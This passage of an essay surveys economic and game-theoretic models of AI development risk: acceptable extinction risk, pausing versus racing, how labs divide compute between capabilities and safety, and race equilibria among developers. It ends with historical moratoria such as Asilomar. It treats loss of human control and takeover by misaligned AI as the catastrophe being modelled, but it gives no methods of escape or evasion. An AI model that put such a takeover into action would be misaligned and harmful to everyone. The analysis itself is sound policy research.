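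The growth rate matters just as much. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the planner uses AI only if it raises growth above 6 per cent a year. At 8 per cent growth, a planner with logarithmic utility would run it for 25 years, instead of 40 years at the 10 per cent Jones assumes. He chose 10 per cent to give AI the benefit of the doubt, since the American economy has grown by about 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years. The literature he cites covers a very wide range of growth rates. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson note that growth could slow at first while firms reorganise, as it did with electricity, while several other economists have explored models in which AI does its own research and consumption becomes infinite within a finite time. If growth falls in the lower part of that range, Jones's planner would not accept even a 1 per cent yearly risk.

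In the model, the risk people would accept also depends on how much they consume. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 per cent. This gives some support to the argument that delay hurts the poorest most, but only if the growth reaches them. Jones assumes that everyone's consumption rises at the same rate.

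### Longer lives and larger gambles

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction when humanity adopts the AI. Adoption either raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year or makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also cut the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which adoption is still worthwhile.

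| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When well-being has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Lower mortality justifies a much larger risk because, as Jones puts it, it comes "in the same units" as extinction risk. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year and adds a death rate of 1 per cent, so halving mortality cuts the combined rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent. By a rough calculation, that makes the future worth a third more. A planner would then accept a 25 per cent risk of extinction for the lower mortality alone, which is nearly all of the 26.5 per cent in the bottom row.

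The argument from benefits therefore depends mostly on medicine. If γ is 2 or 3, the prosperity the White House promises would justify a risk of a few per cent at most. The cures Amodei expects could justify considerably more risk, provided that developing them requires the dangerous systems.

Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if mortality stays the same, because more is at stake. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would also live longer. Jones checked whether this increase was only an effect of faster population growth. With a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan would still justify a 50 per cent risk.

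These figures compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. For anyone who cares about many future generations, adopting AI a few decades later could still secure longer lives for almost all of them, if the risk had fallen by then. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety research can still reduce the risk. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds pauses to his model. According to an August 2025 update, the original code had missed the true optimum, and with corrected code a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

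The same value of life gives a rough idea of how much to spend on safety, the subject of Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). His 2023 paper puts the value of an American life at around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of consumption. Such estimates come from small everyday risks, so they may not hold for sums this large. Even if they do, they only set a limit on what a given reduction in risk is worth, and don't show how much government spending would reduce the risk.

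### When faster growth is safer

Jones's planner could refuse the AI and face no risk of extinction. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, object that the world is already dangerous because nuclear weapons exist whether or not technology advances. At a constant risk of 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 18 per cent over a century and approaches certainty if the world stays as it is for ever.

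Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two ways technological development can reduce this danger. It can bring technical solutions sooner. It also makes people richer, and richer people will pay more for safety, for the same reason that v rises in Jones's model. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as an economy grows, as pollution often does, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth shortens the time spent near the peak in risk.

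That reasoning covers state risk, which accrues for as long as a dangerous technology exists. Transition risk comes from the advance itself, such as an experiment that goes wrong. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, but if the hazard grows faster than the pace of experimentation, running them sooner raises it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth may then be finite, but is still above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all" (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026, a business newsletter's commentary on the paper).

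Suppose, again with invented numbers, that existing technology carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, and that completing the next stage of development in ten years adds a transition risk of 5 per cent. If the yearly transition hazard grows with the square of the speed, completing the stage in five years makes that hazard four times as high for half as long, which doubles the transition risk. Total risk is then about 11 per cent for five years, 7 per cent for ten, 6 per cent for sixteen and 9 per cent for forty. Because the total is lowest at about sixteen years, a society on course to take forty years would lower its risk by speeding up somewhat, while one on course to take five would lower it by slowing down.

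2PM's commentary tells business leaders that slowing technological progress usually makes civilisational failure more likely, and that caution should mean steering progress rather than slowing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the weaker claim that the safest growth rate "may easily be high". The commentary overlooks the possibility that AI is already moving faster than that rate.

Their result is weak evidence against pacing for two further reasons. First, an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), considered "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technologies speed up together. A rule that slowed only frontier AI would leave vaccines and other protective technologies free to advance, except where they depend on frontier AI. Second, most proposals are for a delay of a year or two, while the strongest part of the argument concerns permanent stagnation. At a background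 risk of 0.2 per cent a year, a two-year pause adds 0.4 percentage points of risk. A short pause would be dangerous only if the background risk were far higher, perhaps because of AI systems already in use. In the 2024 version, acceleration can also raise risk if policy fails badly enough, which matters if competition keeps governments from spending on safety.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, reaches a more cautious conclusion by modelling a society that learns how harmful a technology is while different sectors adopt it. The best path is gradual, and adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth is a reason to adopt more slowly. Companies left to themselves get the pace wrong because they do not bear all of the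 damage. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, studies a related problem and finds that making companies liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That is plausible for harms that a court can put a price on, but liability could not be enforced after human extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument also concerns how fast society uses a technology, so it would justify temporarily keeping AI out of hospitals or power grids more readily than halting training, unless training itself is dangerous.

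### Dividing compute between speed and safety

None of these models describes what an AI company would do with extra time. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its computing power (compute) among customers, capability research and safety research in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company gives half of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

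The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, so it adds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it adds up with each gain in capability. This is the same distinction as between state and transition risk. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every increase of 0.69 in S halves both kinds of hazard for the current model and all later ones.

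Slowing down therefore reduces risk only by giving safety research more time. The same gain in capability brings the same step hazard however long it takes, and taking longer adds state hazard. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7 per cent of compute, which extends the 18 months to 30, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to do their research with models 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because it adds the most time near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

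In the model, safety work done in parallel with capability research can reduce the risk of catastrophe considerably, but a one-year pause reduces it further. At full speed the company already does some safety research, which divides the hazard by nearly five over 18 months. Meanwhile, greater capability and a faster pace multiply the hazard by about 1,200, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 75 per cent. If the company moved all of its customers' compute into safety research without slowing down, the risk would be about 29 per cent by Gan's equations, but customers would have no compute while development lasted. If it instead paused capability research for the first year and gave that compute to safety, the risk would be 15 per cent, and customers would keep their share throughout.

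A company that starts capability research late also needs a smaller share of its compute for it. Compute doubles twice in a year, so after a year's delay the company has four times as much. The amount it would have used for capability research on the first day, which was half of its compute then, is now 12.5 per cent of the total. The share is the same at every later stage because compute grows at the same rate on both schedules. The company can therefore repeat the original path exactly, one year late, with 12.5 per cent of its compute instead of 50, and use the rest for safety research or customers.

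### The productivity that a guarantee requires

Gan uses the model to test two promises a regulator might want to make. The first is that the monthly hazard will not exceed a ceiling, which he sets at 0.0492 for the whole industry, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. The second is that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late, since a rival could otherwise overtake.

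Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling and would probably lead to catastrophe within weeks. Safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling, because 2^5.8 is about 57.

Putting all compute into safety research gives it 20 times its usual compute, but diminishing returns mean it goes only 2.74 times as fast. Each halving then takes 2.9 months, and all of them take 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the 18 that development needs at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. So a rule can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes.

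Even 0.57 is too optimistic, because it leaves no compute for building the next models. Gan therefore works out a plan that includes development. The company spends all its compute on safety research for the first year. It then repeats the full-speed path with one eighth of its compute and spends the rest on safety. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Gan hasn't found a plan that works between 0.57 and 0.69, or proved that none exists.

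With safety research productivity at 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. If anything, this understates the plan's advantage, because the 75 per cent figure assumes more productive safety research. The risk under the plan is low because the plan keeps the hazard well below the ceiling most of the time. If the industry stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent.

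This protection leaves customers without AI services for 30 months. Over five years, they lose 13 per cent of the value of those services. The percentage is small because compute and quality grow so much that most of the five-year value comes after month 30. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the loss would be 43 per cent. No company could easily survive 30 months without revenue, and the model leaves out how a company would pay for its computers.

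A regulator that knew safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes could ask for less. The cheapest plan of this type would spend only 7.5 months on safety alone. After that, capability research would get 21 per cent of compute, safety 40 per cent and customers 39 per cent. Customers would lose about half the value of services over two years but only 4.1 per cent over five. The remaining risk would again be 8 per cent. Gan does not weigh these losses against the risk, so his model does not show whether the protection justifies them.

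### When to pause, and what happens afterwards

Bostrom recommends reaching AGI quickly and pausing just before deployment. In Gan's main scenario, however, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start. The company's early model is fairly harmless during the pause, and nearly all of the danger still lies ahead, so new safety knowledge can reduce more of it. A short pause late in the 18 months can even raise the risk, because the company has a dangerous model during the pause and little development remains for the new knowledge to make safer.

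Bostrom argued for waiting on the grounds that stronger models make safety research more productive. In Gan's model, an immediate pause is still best even if that productivity triples over the period. Waiting is better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models. The best time to start the pause is then month 9.2, which lowers the risk to 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for pausing at once. Because this difference is small, a regulator unsure when to pause would lose little by acting early.

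Bostrom and Gan also disagree about how dangerous a finished system is before its release. Bostrom treats this period as a time for controlled study, while Gan counts the model as dangerous for as long as the company operates it. If a company could reliably contain a powerful system while studying it, Bostrom's late pause would look much better.

In Gan's model, the overhang from a pause can also lower the risk of catastrophe. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so a company that resumes with its usual share for capability research moves faster than before. Critics of pausing fear this speedup, but in the model it means the company spends less time with each dangerous system. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, although a pause after about month 13 raises it. The result depends on Gan's assumption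 that step hazard grows in proportion to speed. If it grows faster than that, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow, the speedup after a pause could raise the risk. A company can avoid the speedup by keeping to its original pace and putting the spare compute into safety, but it would have to be willing or forced to do so.

### Safety productivity, which nobody has measured

Gan's example uses the AI Futures Project's judgments of the risk, which are 75 per cent at full speed and 40 per cent if the government caps the risk that companies may take. Gan treats this fall as the effect of a one-year pause and calculates that, to cause it, a month of safety research at the usual 5 per cent of compute would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. No experiment supports that figure, which restates the AI Futures Project's opinion about a year of caution as a monthly rate. The requirement of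 0.57 therefore means that safety research has to be a little more than half as productive as that opinion implies.

Other forecasters think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. He finds that a lower starting risk leaves the 0.57 unchanged, but this is because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 5 per cent and the ceiling stayed the same, one halving would be nearly enough, and safety research would need only about a tenth of the assumed productivity. People who disagree about the danger will therefore also disagree about whether a guarantee is feasible, even if they agree about how productive safety research is.

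If safety research turns out less productive than assumed, a cap on the hazard delays development, while fixed shares of compute keep development on schedule but raise the risk. Under a cap, development falls 25 months behind its full-speed schedule instead of 12 if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as productive. A cap therefore suits someone who fears losing control of AI more than losing the race, and fixed shares suit someone with the opposite fear. A cap is harder to enforce, because assessors would have to measure a hazard that nobody yet knows how to measure. Enforcing fixed shares is also difficult, because inspectors would have to tell safety research from capability research.

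All of this treats the rival's timing as fixed, but a real rival might speed up when it sees the leader pause, or agree to pause too. Gan also assumes that a 12-month delay is tolerable and that the company obeys the rule.

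## Game theory of developers racing each other

A developer's best pace depends on what it expects its rivals to do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why coordination is so difficult when the competitors want the same thing.

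When students ask why anyone is still building AI, the stock reply is that developers are in an arms race, according to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong. A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. In AI development, defecting would mean cutting safety work to go faster. Formal models show that AI development can have this structure, but only for some combinations of risk and reward.

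### Two teams and a shortcut

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

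The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so if µ is 2, the most capable possible team's advantage over the least capable is twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

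Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and its AI always works, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. But if one lowers its safety to 0.82, it wins two-thirds of the time and expects 0.54. The other team's best reply is to lower its safety to about 0.70, which gives the first team a reason to cut further. The cuts end when both reach 0.5. Each then wins half the time with an AI that works half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.25. Both are worse off than when they started, but neither can do better by changing its safety level alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

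The general formula comes from weighing one more small cut, ε. It raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the team gains e whenever the winning AI works. The cost is ε/n, where n is the number of teams, since the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and would now do so with a more dangerous AI. Gain and cost are equal at

s = µ / (e × n)

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

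Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
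| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk falls when capability matters more to winning, because a team then gains less by cutting corners on safety. Lower enmity between teams also reduces it. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ, the importance of capability, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

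In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut precautions. This result depends on each team choosing once, without being able to respond to the others. Models in which developers watch each other and respond tend to favour openness.

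### The lead as a safety margin

The same model contains the best formal case for holding the lead. Suppose everyone knows that the leading team has a capability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.6, and that enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, its score is 0.3, and the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.3. That would give the runner-up a payoff of just under 0.3. Letting the leader win gives the runner-up 0.3, because the leader has a 60 per cent chance of success and that success is worth 0.5 to the runner-up. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety to win, and 0.6 is the highest safety the leader can choose without changing that. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity.

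In this model, a longer lead directly increases safety, as the leadership premise claims. The lead is also easy to lose. If a third team arrives with a capability of 0.8, the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 and the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.2, even though the leader's capability has not changed. Fast following has the same effect. Because the model divides the lead by enmity, a country would gain no safety from measures that doubled both its lead and its rival's enmity. Export controls might be such a measure, although the model does not estimate how much enmity they cause.

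The formula relies on some generous assumptions. It assigns capabilities at random, so developers don't have to race to get ahead. The contest ends when the first AI is built, and a trailing developer's dangerous system matters only if it wins. The leader can use its lead only to be more careful. Later models drop these assumptions, and the case for leading gets weaker in each.

### What it costs to get ahead

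*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. This result follows from the assumption that speed and safety compete for one budget. Safety work that also improved products would weaken the result.

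They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to lose by achieving AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on which side of the critical size the market falls. Mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. A government that wants fewer racers would thus have to accept a more concentrated industry, which Sacks and Vance suspect the leading firms want.

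*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends Gan's single-company model of takeoff to three rivals, each choosing how much of its compute goes to capability research. Each company has two reasons to go faster than it would under a common rule. It bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and arriving early improves its odds of winning the commercial prize. In the model, takeoff lasts 18 months when the companies race, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under the common rule that is best for the three of them together, takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1 per cent.

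Most of the gap in risk comes from the contest for the prize. If Gan removes only the contest, over 90 per cent of the gap disappears. The share depends on whether he removes the contest first or second, and the average over the two orders is 65 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the average is 44 per cent.

In Gan's model, one more month of delay at full speed would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. The companies discount the future by only 0.25 per cent a month, so a company that counts a third of the hazard should accept a month's delay whenever it lowers the hazard by more than 0.0075. The delay would lower it by eleven times that much, yet the companies in the model refuse it, so something else must make speed valuable to them. Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes them choose the assumed pace. His result therefore shows how fierce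 competition would have to be to explain an 18-month takeoff. It does not measure competition between real companies. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest produces the assumed pace.

In this model, more safety effort does not substitute for slowing down. If every company had to give a quarter of its compute to safety research, five times the usual share, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI, so each still gains as much from speeding up. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down somewhat too, which contradicts the simplest version of the claim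 that development continues regardless. The risk falls, but by much less than it would under a rule that applied to every company.

### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely both to win a decisive advantage and to cause a disaster. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it safely, unless its rival has already won.

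The laggard affects the safety of this race even when the leader is careful. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is so far behind that a gamble would hardly help, it holds back, and the race is safer than if the two were level. But a hostile laggard that is only somewhat behind may deploy early because it has no other chance of winning, and the leader may then take more risks as well. The three researchers doubt that Britain would cut corners to match a new American weapon, but think Russia might. The danger falls if a hostile laggard catches up, so a country that wants to stay ahead can face more danger from a hostile rival kept just behind it than from a level one.

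The paper's other result is that a safety improvement could make a disaster more likely overall. At an enmity of 0.3, if the powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent per attempt, there is an equilibrium in which neither the leader nor the laggard deploys anything while the gap between them lasts. Below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall risk, because it would tempt both states to deploy. Further improvements do reduce the overall risk once the technology is safe enough.

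This result is awkward for anyone relying on safety research done alongside AI development. It holds only if states can choose how powerful a version to deploy and track the risk closely enough to react to a change of a few percentage points. A rule that fixed how powerful a version anyone could deploy would preserve the benefit of the research.

### Will a leader spend its lead?

A company can use its lead to increase profit instead of improving safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each race, slow down or pause at any moment. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate that the firms do not control. While the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

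A leader in this model may stop and let the follower catch up, but only if the leader is not too far beyond the safe level. When safety research is far behind, the leader never stops racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would continue during the wait.

The leader's choice also depends on what it expects the follower to do afterwards. In one example, a leader exactly at the safe level has a small lead. If it expects the follower to catch up and then keep to a safe pace alongside it, slowing down is worthwhile. If it expects the follower to race whatever happens, it races too, because racing earns slightly more than slowing down (0.3448 against 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit).

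### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The model also shows when AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as a firm at full speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profit twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the hazard be constant whenever capabilities are beyond the safe level, and let both firms choose a pace once and for all. "Pacing" here means advancing exactly as fast as safety research. With the discount rate from Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm's discounted profits, per unit of its initial profit, are:

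| Hazard beyond the safe level | Both pace | Race while the rival paces | Both race | Pace while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

At a hazard of 0.3 the firms face no dilemma, because they earn more if both race than if both pace. Their earnings don't reflect the harm a disaster would do to other people. At 0.9 they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if both paced than if both raced. At 1.2 they are in what game theorists call an assurance game or stag hunt, where a firm prefers to pace as long as its rival does and races only if it expects its rival to race. Both will pace only if each trusts the other to do so.

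Critics of racing believe superintelligence belongs in the bottom row. If losing control of it would destroy the winner along with everyone else, a selfish state has good reason to hold back as long as its rivals do. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing can be irrational even for such a state. *Against racing to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that racing is in nobody's self-interest, because international cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much lower risk.

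Whether a state should race depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose a state values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and disaster at 0, and has an even chance of winning a race. If it stays out and lets the rival build AI without pressure, there is a 10 per cent risk of disaster, so staying out is worth 0.45. Racing is worth 0.75 if nothing goes wrong, so the state should race only if the risk of disaster in a race is below 40 per cent. A state that values its rival's success at 0.1 should race even at a risk of 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about the danger of losing control can still disagree about racing. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to spread censorship and surveillance everywhere, as Thierer does, will accept far more risk than someone who expects it to be merely unwelcome.

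In both cases the state would still prefer a deal in which neither side races. The case for racing against a determined rival therefore doesn't count against trying for an agreement first.

### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Firms that can see and respond to each other's moves can escape the prisoner's dilemma in the middle row. Each can pace as long as the other does and race forever if the other defects. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. Racing also remains an equilibrium, so visibility doesn't guarantee cooperation. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to the safe level. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance beyond that level, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast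 as the firms can.

Secrecy undermines the threat because a company's internal models can be months ahead of its released ones, and its rival may see only the latter. With the middle row's numbers, a firm that races gets 0.34 if the rival notices at once and almost 0.42 if the rival never notices, compared with 0.40 for pacing. A firm therefore gains by cheating if detection takes long enough. Outside evaluators who work within each company and report on unreleased models would shorten that delay. They would not be needed to deter cheating at a hazard of 1.2, and they would achieve nothing at 0.3 because both firms want to race anyway.

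In *Racing to Ruin*, rivalry can make two firms stop developing new technology much later, even when each sees at once that the other has stopped. In the paper's model, only development creates danger, so a firm that stops adds no further risk and can go on selling what it has. Suppose progress raises the value of the market at a rate of 0.3, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. Two firms that split the market evenly whatever they do will stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, after running a 22 per cent risk of disaster. If being more advanced brings a larger share of the market, they may not stop until the hazard reaches 0.8, after running a 78 per cent risk.

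When firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival is a type that would never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. For faster detection to help, it has to be fast enough that a firm that stops can expect a prompt response.

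### Sharing the gains and paying for the damage

Sharing the benefits reduces what a developer loses by coming second. In Armstrong's model, if the winner gave a third of the value to the loser, two teams with an enmity of 1 would behave as if their enmity were 0.5. At µ = 1, with all capabilities known, the risk of disaster would fall from 67 to 42 per cent.

Sharing knowledge can work in the same way. Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because no company could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research added. Instant and complete fast following removes the reason to race in this model, whereas the case for leadership treats fast following as a threat to the careful leader. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign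 developers who have agreed to nothing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself, but when the rewards of dominance are high, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

Liability makes developers pay for the harm their carelessness causes. Armstrong's model leaves it out, but it is easy to add. In the two-team example where safety falls to 0.5, penalizing a team that causes a disaster by half the value of a success would raise safety to 0.83, and a penalty equal to the full value would restore full precautions. Liability would also help in the top row of the payoff table, where firms race because they ignore the harm to others. As with Gans's proposal, nobody could enforce it after human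 extinction.

### Which game are real companies playing?

None of these papers measures how much an AI company would gain by being first or how large the hazard is, so we cannot use them to determine which row of the table describes the industry. The companies may also disagree about which row applies. A firm that thinks the hazard is low will race even if its rival correctly believes that both would be better off pacing.

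Companies may also disagree about whose AI would be safer. Most of the models assume that every developer is equally likely to build safe AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that when developers invest different amounts in safety research, this can create what it calls a "Saviour's Trap", in which there is an extra reward for saving the world from a less careful rival. Anthropic's reasons for being at the frontier could fit that description. If several developers each believe they are the careful one, that belief intensifies the race whether or not one of them is right.

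The models also leave out Amodei's race to the top. Neither Armstrong's teams nor Gan's companies win customers or recruits by being careful, so the models cannot be used to test whether good practice spreads through the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

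People also may not behave as the equilibria predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind led participants to make unsafe choices. A taste for risk alone could not explain these choices. The participants had far less at stake than a company's board, but their behaviour looks more like a failure of trust than a fixed preference for racing.

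## Technologies that were slowed, stopped or built anyway

Scientists and governments tried to hold back other technologies before AI, and their record tests the claim that development continues whatever anyone declares. In 2026 the AI industry gave competition as the reason it would continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among American developers that progress may soon have to slow down, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to investors. It cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, and treats this money as a bet on speed.

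Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* that people often assume a technology is inevitable without checking. She listed valuable technologies that societies have delayed or given up, including nuclear power, human cloning and much medical research. Her examples include a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s, without a treaty or a world government.

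Governments in a supposed race do not always act as if they were in one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on AI chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government determined to win above all else would be unlikely to do that, unless it thought selling chips would keep China dependent on American suppliers.

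### Biologists who agreed to wait

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. *Trust in Science* describes two types. One gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into DNA that can copy itself.

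The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* calls this moratorium voluntary and widely accepted. Nobody inspected laboratories, but the field was small, and a researcher who broke the moratorium could hardly publish the results. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, 134 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide what should follow, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

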